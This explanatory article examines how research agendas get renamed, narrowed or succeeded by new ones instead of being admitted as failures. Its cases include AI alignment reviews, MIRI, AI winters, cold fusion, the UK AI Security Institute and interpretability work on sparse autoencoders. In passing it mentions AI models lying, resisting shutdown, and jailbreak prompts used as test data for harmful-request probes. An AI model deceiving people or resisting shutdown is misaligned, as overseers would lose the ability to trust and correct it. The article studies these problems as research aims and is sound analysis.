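# Renaming and Reframing Research Agendas Instead of Conceding Failure

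## What a research agenda promises and what counts as its failure

A research agenda is a named, lasting plan of research with an aim, a method and a claim about why success would matter. Instead of announcing failure, researchers whose agenda has stalled can rename the work, settle for a smaller aim, or start a new agenda that grows out of the old one. Any of these can be sensible, but it may also leave outsiders unaware that the researchers never achieved their original aim.

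AI alignment research, which supplies many of the documented cases, tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people supervising them. The field has no agreed theory of what a solution would look like, so researchers have gathered around competing plans. A plan with a name is easier to fund and join than a loose interest in a topic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, sorts the field into about 70 agendas. It defines an agenda loosely, grouping papers because they have similar methods or aims, or merely because the people who lead and do the work have social ties.

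### The parts of an agenda

Six parts of an agenda can change independently, and an invented example shows them more clearly than a real one. In the example, four researchers announce an agenda called Lantern in 2021.

| Part | Lantern in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Label | "Lantern" |
| People | Four researchers at one university, on a foundation grant |
| Problem | People cannot tell when an AI model is lying to them |
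| Method | Train a second model to translate the first model's internal computations into English |
| Aim | A translator that exposes every deliberate lie a model tells |
| Payoff claim | Developers could question a model about its plans before release, and trust the answers |

The payoff claim is the stated reason why reaching the aim would help. People in the field usually call it a "theory of change" or "theory of impact".

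Suppose the four relaunch Lantern in 2023 as "Model Forensics" and change nothing else. That is renaming, a change of label while the aim and method stay much the same. It doesn't harm the research, but anyone who searches for Lantern in 2025 will find a project that apparently went quiet two years before. A change of people can mislead in the same way. If the founders leave and two doctoral students carry on with the identical plan, someone reading the old staff page could wrongly conclude that the project ended. The original team might instead drop the translator and try to catch lies by asking a model the same question in fifty disguised forms. That would be a new method for the same aim, which they could still fail to achieve.

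Changing the aim is more serious. If the translator catches nine lies in ten on the team's test set, and the researchers begin to describe Lantern as a project for catching most lies, that is narrowing, a reduction of the aim, whether or not the label changes. Nine in ten may be a fine result, but the payoff claim depended on catching every lie, and a developer who asks a model whether it plans to sabotage something cares a great deal about the tenth. If the researchers still promise trustworthy questioning before release, the narrower aim no longer supports that promise.

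They might instead change only the claimed payoff, which is probably the hardest change to notice. They now say the translator will not make questioning safe but will give regulators something to look at. In *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment work fed into AI progress, a critic who joined OpenAI in 2021 argues that such reasons are easy to come up with, because the future could go in so many ways that a motivated researcher can nearly always find one in which the work matters. The post is a polemic against former allies, but this point holds up without the rest of it.

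Suppose Lantern closes, and two of its researchers use the remaining grant money to found Compass, which studies whether models keep to their instructions when users push them to misbehave. Compass is a successor programme, a new agenda that takes over the people, problem or funding of an older one. Its aim is different, and achieving it would not show whether a lie translator is possible.

Problems outlast agendas because many agendas address the same problem. On the website that accompanies the 2025 review, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 that address the problem that a capable system has reason to resist shutdown or modification. Almost anyone in the field can therefore truthfully say "We are still working on the problem," whatever has happened to a particular aim.

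### Ways of ending badly

Lantern could come to grief for several reasons, and only some of them count against the idea behind it.

Somebody might show that the aim is impossible, for instance by building a model whose internals look identical when it lies and when it makes an honest mistake. The idea would then be wrong, at least as stated, and the field would have learned something lasting.

A stall is more ambiguous. The translator catches 90% of lies in 2022, 91% in 2023 and 91% in 2024. This is evidence against the idea, and it is stronger evidence if more effort went into the work. Three flat years from forty well-equipped people should worry a funder more than three flat years from four people on a modest grant.

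A rival group might also find a cheaper method, such as training models to confess, that works nearly as well at a tenth of the cost. Lantern's idea would then no longer be worth paying for, even if it was sound.

Time matters more in alignment than in most sciences, since a safety method has to be ready before the systems that need it. Arb Research collected the dates that leaders of the large AI companies had given for the full automation of AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. An agenda that needs fifteen years misses all of those dates, so its payoff claim fails even though its aim remains achievable. Something like this happened to AISafety.com, a startup that meant to contribute to solving alignment. In *Retrospective*, its founder, Elverlin (2023), blamed the failure on rapid advances in large language models, along with the ordinary difficulties of startups.

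An agenda can also lose its funding and staff. An employer can disband the team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment group in 2024, or a foundation can decline to renew a grant. Such a loss is evidence about the idea only if the funder withdrew because the research had stalled, and outsiders often cannot find out the reason.

A project can also fail because people run it badly. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, an organiser describes bringing people together for up to five weeks to work on what the post calls the hard part of alignment. The programme drew 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates, and went wrong "largely due to fixable mistakes". A programme of a few weeks is much smaller than a research agenda, but in both cases poor execution leaves the idea untested.

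A rough way to sort these cases is to ask whether the researchers would have reached the aim with more time, more money and competent management. For an impossible aim the answer is no, for a stalled one nobody knows, and for the others it is at least maybe. But the causes seldom act alone, because agendas that stall lose staff and a shortage of staff can itself make an agenda stall. Researchers who write the history of their own project choose which cause to put first, and a lack of time reflects better on the project than an approach that did not work.

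Researchers can also reach their aim and still be wrong about the payoff. *What just happened?* makes this charge about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers did much to develop it, and as engineering it worked. But the critic argues that it helped to turn language models into a mass product, ChatGPT, and so sped up the progress that alignment researchers feared. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who worked on the technique, has answered that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with ordinary training on good example dialogues. The critic counters with OpenAI's own report that its raters preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to one of 175 billion trained without it. That result is striking evidence about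 the quality of the answers, but it bears less directly on how much the launch depended on them, and the dispute is still open.

### What a concession is, and why the occasion for one seldom comes

A concession is a public statement in which researchers acknowledge that they did not reach a stated aim or no longer pursue it. It has to come from the people who took on the aim, so a critic's post-mortem or a reviewer's guess does not count. They do not have to call the idea bad. Elverlin conceded in the first lines of his post, where he named the attempt, called it a failure and gave his reasons. The Lantern team could concede in one sentence by writing that they set out to catch every lie, now catch nine in ten and do not expect to do better. A launch post for Compass that never mentions Lantern is not a concession, even if everything in it is true.

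Alignment researchers rarely have to admit that an agenda has failed. Many agendas concern systems that nobody has built yet, so a method can do well on today's models without anyone learning whether it will work on those later systems. Success also usually means that a disaster does not happen. *What just happened?* gives the example of "overhang" arguments, which some researchers used to defend faster AI progress now on the ground that slowing it would lead to a more sudden jump later. Someone can always imagine a worse history than the actual one, so in a sense no event could refute the argument, though *What just happened?* argues that it has held up poorly.

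The rest of the reason is that some of the field's aims are not written down by the people pursuing them. The largest single line of work, which two teams of reviewers call "iterative alignment", nudges models towards better behaviour by adjusting their outputs in training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by the forum writers technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), estimates that it has more than 1,000 full-time workers. The reviewers supplied a theory of change for it themselves and marked that theory "imputed". Arb Research describes the same line of work as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", so nobody is in a position to concede on its behalf. Similarly, Arb Research's entry for OpenAI gives the company's public alignment agenda as "None" and points to one researcher's personal views instead, which leaves no published aim that the company could be seen to miss.

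### The shallow reviews as a record

Researchers concede failure so rarely that an outsider has to rely on records other people keep. A yearly record for AI safety began in 2023, when two people indexed every active agenda they could find, with a summary, a theory of change, some names and a rough estimate of the funding. In Manifund's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, a request for funds to produce the next edition, one of them recalls that they talked to a couple of dozen researchers and were not paid for the work.

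The 2023 review opened by complaining that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to be useful, and that there was no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed", or how one line of work related to another. One of its writers added that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he arrived. People who wanted to know what had happened mostly asked around. As late as July 2024, the forum user tlevin (2024) put the question to a Slack channel at Constellation, a research centre in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted the anonymised replies as *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*. The replies are a useful snapshot, but they also suggest that the knowledge was held by people who shared an office.

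The funding request promised an update on "progress, shutdowns, trends". To produce it, technicalities and colleagues started from the 2023 list and moved every agenda without public output that year into a separate section. They put agendas they knew to be inactive under the heading "Graveyard". They spent about an hour on each entry, used only public information, and warned readers that activity is not progress.

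The graveyard is the closest thing the field had to a record of what had ended, but it mixes up the parts of an agenda. It lists an institute (FHI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute), a line of theory (the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an OpenAI team, and, in one case, just a name, "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'", which led to an exchange in the comments about whether the name, the team or the agenda had ended. It also lists "Krueger Lab Cambridge", but "Krueger Lab Mila" appears earlier among the active groups, so the lab seems to have moved. No entry includes a cause.

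Readers' corrections show what else the reviewers' method missed. A researcher whose work was listed in 2023 was left out in 2024, wrote in to say that he was still working on it, and got his entry back. Another asked the reviewers to list his agenda as "Dovetail research" instead of "Altair agent foundations", and mentioned that he had not yet published the new name anywhere. The reviewers learned of that renaming only because he told them. They also changed the 2023 list's "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment", on the principle that a name should be one the people it covers would endorse. The principle is reasonable, but a reader who compares the two lists by heading will see one agenda disappear and another appear.

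Arb Research put far more work into the 2025 edition. The team spent about two hours on each entry and gathered more than 3,000 links, of which it kept roughly 800, against some 300 the year before. It consulted people from most of the agendas about work it might have missed, and asked 50 researchers for a quick check. It also said that it tracks things that "didn't pan out". Yet the 2025 graveyard has only two entries: half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and a line of work on the science of evaluations, with a pointer to work that may contradict the listing. Two endings against some 70 live agendas is a suspiciously low rate. Other agendas probably faded, merged or reappeared under another heading, and the reviewers themselves split and merged many headings that year. They warn that their categories are specific to 2025 and that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong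 evidence of anything.

The review's scale also led to errors. The reviewers used language models to filter and sort links, and a commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, found that three of the outputs listed for it had nonexistent titles attached to real links. The only critique listed in the entry was entirely made up.

Other surveys of the field are less help on this question because they do not follow agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges research by area, such as risk assessment or verification, and an area, unlike an agenda, cannot fail. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts the companies' public papers by category, and was corrected after faulty code left out some relevant papers. Such a count can show declining interest in a topic, but not which plan somebody gave up.

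The shallow reviews do better, since they at least list each agenda and have a place for the dead ones. They can show when researchers go quiet or leave, or when a team closes. They mostly miss narrowing, because the reviewers describe each agenda afresh every year, as it stands that year. For instance, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety site, defines the work by contrast with the more ambitious aim of completely reverse-engineering a model, but its summary does not record who once held that aim or when they gave it up. To find that out, a reader has to go back to what the researchers wrote and compare the dates.

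## Changing the name of a line of research

The comparison is simplest when researchers have changed only the name. Even then, it takes some judgement to decide whether the aim and method have stayed "much the same", because researchers revise their plans all the time. One test is to pick a possible result and ask whether it would count as success under both names. A translator that exposes every deliberate lie would count as success for both the invented Lantern project and its relaunch as "Model Forensics". If the relaunched team would accept a translator that exposes nine lies in ten, they have also narrowed the aim, and the new name makes this harder to notice because few readers will look up the old description.

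Researchers who change only the name of their work don't need to concede failure, since they are still trying to do what they promised. The new name can still mislead, depending on what the old one would have told a reader. People often ask about motive first, but motive is harder to establish than whether the aim changed. Comparing old and new documents usually shows whether the aim changed, but researchers seldom write down that they chose a name to escape a bad reputation.

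### The retitled agenda at MIRI

The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In December 2014 it published its main research plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They proposed six topics, most of them mathematical. These included decision theory (what makes one available action better than another) and logical uncertainty (how to reason about claims that one lacks the resources to prove).

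On 15 July 2016, MIRI added a note to its 2014 announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, explaining that the paper would appear in a Springer anthology as "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI hoped the new title would distinguish the agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel. When it launched the second agenda, MIRI repeated this explanation and said its researchers would divide their time about equally between the two. The second agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows out of existing machine-learning methods, while the first assumed less about when and how it would arrive. Both were about aligning very capable AI with human interests, so readers could no longer tell from the old title which agenda the paper described.

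Soares and Fallenstein (2014) toned down several claims when they retitled the report *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, but kept its report number, three questions and six topics. The first version opens by forecasting that, barring catastrophe, progress in AI will clearly lead one day to agents at or above the human level. The later version makes this forecast conditional on progress continuing unabated. Soares and Fallenstein had written that theoretical advances would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, and changed this to "markedly easier". They had called it crucial that "the theory come first", but now wanted "certain theoretical insights" to come first. They also reduced a short section headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" to a sentence about the risks of starting early, and added that it was unclear whether the problems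 could be fully solved.

Neither version gives a revision date, so these edits may predate the new title. They may have been made to suit an academic anthology, but that is a guess. A result that satisfied the first version would also satisfy the second, so this counts as a renaming with some softer wording. MIRI did not appear to be hiding stalled research, since it was then reporting substantial progress, including a breakthrough in logical uncertainty. It admitted failure years later, in a separate statement.

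According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, the second agenda "got cancelled" when two of the people behind it left MIRI, so the new name now distinguishes the old agenda from one that has ended. On its page for the agenda, MIRI lists the paper under the new title with the date 2014, although the annotated bibliography listed below it keeps the old title. A reader could conclude that the plan had always been called "agent foundations". The dated two-sentence note on the original announcement corrects that impression.

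### AI under other names

According to computing folklore, funding for artificial intelligence collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and after each of these "AI winters" researchers continued the same work under safer names.

In his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. Britain did cut its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. But Haigh, as summarised by the podcast network TWiT, attributes the story of a wider collapse to insiders at a few privileged laboratories who had lost easy government money. If he is right, AI researchers had much less of a collapse to hide from in the 1970s.

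AI's second collapse came in the late 1980s. *AI winter*, a Wikipedia article in a copy archived in 2014, dates the crash in the market for Lisp machines, computers built for AI programming, to 1987, and the end of new AI spending by the US Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. Haigh describes the consequences in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell to its lowest point around 1999. Corporate teams that had developed "expert systems", programs that automate decisions by applying rules written down in advance, could no longer expect the AI label to bring money or respect, and some continued under other names. In the 1990s the basic idea came back as "business logic".

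This fits the definition of renaming fairly well in terms of method, because programmers were still encoding rules to automate decisions. The aim also stayed the same for a company that wanted to process insurance claims automatically. But it narrowed for researchers who had hoped to reproduce human intelligence. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, called this "a retreat into specialized subproblems".

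Universities seem to have renamed their AI work less than the folklore suggests. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left for other areas, although grants became harder to get, which hurt students and postdocs.

Haigh's account complicates the common claim that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting weighted connections between simple units, are AI research that survived as "machine learning". The leading AI researchers had pushed neural networks out of the field by the 1980s, so most of the people who revived them were already outside it. Haigh also cites another historian, Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers already identified with machine learning or pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s, so the label can't have been invented to escape the 1987 crash. Speech recognition is also hard to describe as renamed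 AI, because the US defence research agency ARPA classed it as AI in the 1970s, while IBM, which did some of the most successful work, did not think of its own group that way.

There is less evidence of motive than of the slump. John Markoff's *New York Times* article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) reported that some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". Markoff doesn't name any of them there, and he was writing well over a decade after the crash. Haigh's remark about company teams is about incentives. Both accounts are plausible, and together they make it likely that many people avoided the label, but they can't show how many did or what any particular team was thinking.

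Researchers also chose names for other reasons. According to a history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, the term "knowledge-based systems" was coined about 25 years after the 1956 workshop that launched AI, and so before the crash. Its inventors mistakenly believed that it raised fewer philosophical problems. The same history reports that John McCarthy insisted on "artificial intelligence" for the workshop partly to attract a different crowd, because an earlier book, titled *Automata Studies* against his wishes, had drawn only highly mathematical papers. Haigh calls "artificial intelligence" a brand invented to win funding. If so, those who later dropped it for commercial reasons were treating it much as its founders had.

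### Cold fusion and its successors in name

Cold fusion researchers had a worse reputation to escape, and it came from their own central claim. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a tabletop cell with a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion at about room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most could not. In November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy's Energy Research Advisory Board found the evidence unpersuasive and recommended against a special research programme, though it was sympathetic to modest support for well-focused experiments through the usual channels.

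A small community carried on, and over the following years its members increasingly called the subject "low-energy nuclear reactions" or "condensed matter nuclear science". No single person made the change and it has no exact date, although the International Society for Condensed Matter Nuclear Science, founded in 2004, adopted the second name. The stated reason for the change is respectable, since "fusion" names a mechanism that nobody had established, and some of the reported effects, such as one element turning into another, need not involve fusion. Critics suspect that the community wanted to leave the reputation of 1989 behind. Both motives may have played a part, because a researcher who believes the effect is real has good reason to want a name that doesn't lead people to dismiss the work.

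The community still had much the same central aim, to show that nuclear reactions in metals near room temperature release useful heat, so in that respect the change was a renaming.

The new name did not separate the subject from its past. When proponents asked the Department of Energy for another review, its 2004 *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* explicitly compared the results with those of 1989. The 18 reviewers split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling. Roughly two-thirds did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, and only one found it convincing. The department noted that the instruments for measuring heat had improved a good deal, but that the conclusions were similar to those of the first review. Most reviewers favoured funding individual, well-designed proposals, which is close to what the 1989 panel had recommended.

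A later search went back to the old name. Google funded a programme across several institutions, and Berlinguette and colleagues (2019) reported on it in *Nature* under the title *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*. They had not yet found any evidence of the effect claimed in 1989, but they thought that metals loaded with hydrogen, and low-energy nuclear reactions, deserved more study. The label "low-energy nuclear reactions" is broader than the original claim. Taken literally, it includes ordinary physics, since physicists can measure the reactions that occur when a beam drives nuclei together at modest energies. A group could therefore publish a sound result under the new label that does nothing to support the claim about heat, and a reader who wants to know whether cold fusion was vindicated has to check which of the two the result concerns.

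Advocates still dispute that the effect is absent, and failing to find it doesn't prove them wrong. But two official reviews and a well-funded search are a substantial record, and most of it is easier to find under "cold fusion" than under the newer name. The field's main conference series has kept the initials ICCF, from "International Conference on Cold Fusion", so readers can still trace the work back to its old name.

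### A new name with a new remit

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

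An institute is broader than a research agenda, but its remit can be treated as its aim. When the government launched this institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. A study showing that a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men would have fallen within that remit but falls outside the new one. By that test, the government changed the institute's aim as well as its name. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

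Kyle nevertheless said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, added that its focus had been on security from the start. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias unless the institute had never done much work on bias. If so, which is possible, the 2023 promise was too broad and the government narrowed the published remit to match the work. That would still change what the public could expect from the institute, even if its research stayed the same.

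Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He also explained, as the press release had not, that other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. He warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. An institute that still worries about models escaping human direction has not simply made the turn to cybersecurity described in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

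Others suspected a political motive. TechRadar discussed the new name alongside a government growth plan that, as TechCrunch had noticed, never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, connected it with AI companies' moves into defence and national security work. The government's press release gave the critics some support, since it also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic and presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". None of this shows that the stated reason was false. Kyle was open about wanting growth, and a government can want both a more accurate name and a friendlier signal to industry.

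### The same name with a different meaning

The meaning of a name can also change while the name stays the same, which is harder to notice because there is no announcement to look up. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces such a change in "mechanistic interpretability", a name for research into how neural networks work internally.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that he and his colleagues began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish their work, which aimed to trace a model's computation, from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer and were then attracting much scepticism. In 2021 some of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, described the goal as reverse engineering, like a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable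 source code.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, meaning steps that demonstrably produce part of its output. Their example is the "induction head", a pattern of components that lets a language model continue the sequence ABABA with B by finding what followed A earlier. A looser meaning covers any research on a model's internals, whether or not it shows what causes what. The third covers work by a particular community, many of whose members were drawn in by worries about existential risk from AI, and the fourth covers all interpretability research.

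The meaning drifted so far that researchers who call their work mechanistic have taken up methods related to saliency, which the phrase was coined to exclude. In a guide to the field, the researcher Neel Nanda classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but put a well-known paper that used it outside the category. Some researchers have proposed a stricter definition than the original, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they explain only one step in that path.

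Researchers who had studied language models since about 2016 under other headings then began to adopt the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer mostly practical reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza. Their account is partial, since both had published in the older community and they rely heavily on researchers' social media posts for the resentments between the two communities. But they quote the definitions of the term, so a reader can compare them. People moved towards this label because it attracted money, the opposite of what happened in the AI winter.

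A funder might read that mechanistic interpretability is making excellent progress. Under the loose meaning, this might be true because a team found an internal signal that correlates with lying, even though nobody had reverse-engineered anything. The funder would then credit the 2021 aim with a success at a much easier one. This can happen without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since said that its own name does not matter, which is reasonable as long as people also write down what the team is trying to do.

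### When a new name hides something

A new name hides something when it keeps readers from information the old name would have led them to, most importantly a change of aim. The UK institute's new name concealed little, because it was arguably more accurate than the old one and the government published the exclusion of bias alongside it. The claim that "the work won't change" was more misleading than the word "Security" in the new name.

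The record of past results matters nearly as much, and whether a new name obscures it depends on the source of the stigma. An engineer who wrote payroll rules in 1992 and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" was escaping other people's broken promises, which readers didn't need to know about to judge the payroll system. A cold fusion researcher who says "condensed matter nuclear science" is partly escaping the results of tests of a claim he is still making. He may have a good technical objection to the old name, but newcomers and investors need those results, so he should refer plainly to 1989. The same would apply to an alignment team that relaunched a stalled method under a new title.

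Correcting a misleading label should be the easiest kind of change to defend, and MIRI's correction is a reasonable model. The institute gave the old title, the new title, the date and the reason in one place. It also left the original announcement up, so anyone who doubts the explanation can compare the two papers.

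## Narrowing the aim: interpretability research from 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability kept its name, but the meaning of the term loosened. At the start of December 2025, one of the field's best-known teams, at Google DeepMind, also announced that it had settled for a smaller aim. The case is unusually easy to follow because the team had already published experiments with discouraging results, and it now published its reasons and a reply to people who asked whether it was giving up.

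The test for a renaming, which compares what would count as success before and after the change, also identifies a narrowing. Researchers have narrowed their aim if every result that would have satisfied the old aim also satisfies the new one, and some lesser results now do too. For example, a team has narrowed its aim if it wanted to explain a whole network and now wants to explain only the parts behind the network's dangerous behaviour. A team that turns to making the network cheaper to run has chosen a different aim, because a full explanation of the network would no longer count as success.

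Researchers often have good reason to narrow an aim, and a group that finds its problem ten times harder than it thought would be foolish to go on as before. But the group then needs to reassess its claim about what the research will achieve, as the invented Lantern team needed to.

### Complete reverse-engineering

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until it gives good answers, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how those numbers work. The ambitious aim in interpretability is to recover that explanation in full. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives a small example from Anthropic, the AI company he runs. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal signal for "Dallas" sets off one for "Texas", which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Complete reverse-engineering would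 explain everything the model does in this way, including things that nobody thought to ask about.

People wanted a complete account of a model so that they could rule out deception. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of course by the DeepMind team he leads, Neel Nanda (2025) summed up the old hope as reverse-engineering a model so fully that people could be sure it contained no deception. A partial account can't give that assurance, since the deception might be in the unexplained part.

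The early obstacle was that single neurons, the basic units of a network, mostly make no sense on their own. One neuron may respond to several unrelated words and ideas. Amodei and his colleagues called this superposition and concluded that a network mixes its concepts so it can hold more of them than it has neurons.

### What a sparse autoencoder takes in and gives out

At each stage of its work, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. According to the usual hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list, and the model adds together the few patterns that apply to the text in front of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this addition. It takes in the model's activations, converts them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds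 the original activations from that longer list. In symbols,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where x is the original list, each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of one entry, or "latent". Training adjusts the autoencoder to make two things small at once, the error in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the latents it uses:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of latents. The second term makes the autoencoder "sparse". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents to describe activations of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 latents active at a time.

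The useful output of the autoencoder is the short list of active latents. A sentence about a court case might activate one latent for legal language and another for the past tense. Researchers interpret a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most, and they often have a language model write the description. They don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder can reveal unexpected ones.

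Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million such concepts in one of its mid-sized models, though he thought even a small model might hold a billion or more. When Anthropic's researchers artificially strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge concept, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

DeepMind's researchers thought that autoencoders might make any activation readable, which would have made much of the rest of interpretability easier. The strongest hope was that the latents would match a canonical set of true concepts inside the model, giving researchers the list of components they need to reverse-engineer it completely.

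No one has a list of the true concepts inside a real model to check an autoencoder against, so researchers scored autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of latents. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team spent much of 2024 improving these scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a smaller error that was still far from zero implied about an autoencoder's usefulness.

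### Tests against simpler tools

The team then tried autoencoders on a practical task, detecting from a chat model's activations whether the user is asking for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all at DeepMind, published the test in March 2025. The standard tool for this task is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples.

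Smith and colleagues expected probes that use autoencoder latents to do better on unfamiliar data. A probe that uses every number in an activation can learn incidental patterns in its training examples, such as punctuation habits. Limiting the probe to a few meaningful latents should make it rely on the concept itself and so work better when the examples change.

They trained on 4,046 prompts, a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, and disguised some harmful requests with "jailbreaks", wordings designed to trick a model into complying. They also wrapped some harmful text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent instructions. They scored a probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5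 is guessing.

The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Most probes that used a single latent were much worse. Probes that used about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but, contrary to the prediction, did worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, because the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the task needed.

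One task is weak evidence, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Each was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on a validation set, and the researchers score that choice on separate test data, so the test results can't influence which method is picked.

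With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured autoencoders. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer far rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the training examples. Autoencoders brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When the researchers changed the test material in eight of the tasks, the autoencoder probes often performed worse than ordinary ones. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

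Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why they could not reproduce it. Their own probes used only the end of each text, and the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on just 2.2% of tasks. When the autoencoder probes could use the whole text, as Anthropic's had, they won on 19.6% of tasks. That figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way of using the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

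Both studies found autoencoders somewhat useful for finding faults in data. Smith and colleagues discovered from the latents that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have classified the examples by looking for question marks. They corrected this before the main test, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space, but they could reach the same conclusion with an ordinary probe.

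The two studies agree closely, though they are not independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

### How much the results count against autoencoders

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind team had read its probing result too broadly. He argued that the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false, and probes might hold up no better on new material, even if an autoencoder perfectly split a model's activations into understandable concepts.

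To make the same point, another reader imagined a model that has no concept of "harmful intent" as the benchmark defines it, but has a similar concept, "schmarmful intent", that overlaps with it almost entirely. An autoencoder that found schmarmful intent would describe the model correctly but still do worse on the benchmark than a linear probe, because researchers fit the probe directly to the benchmark's labels.

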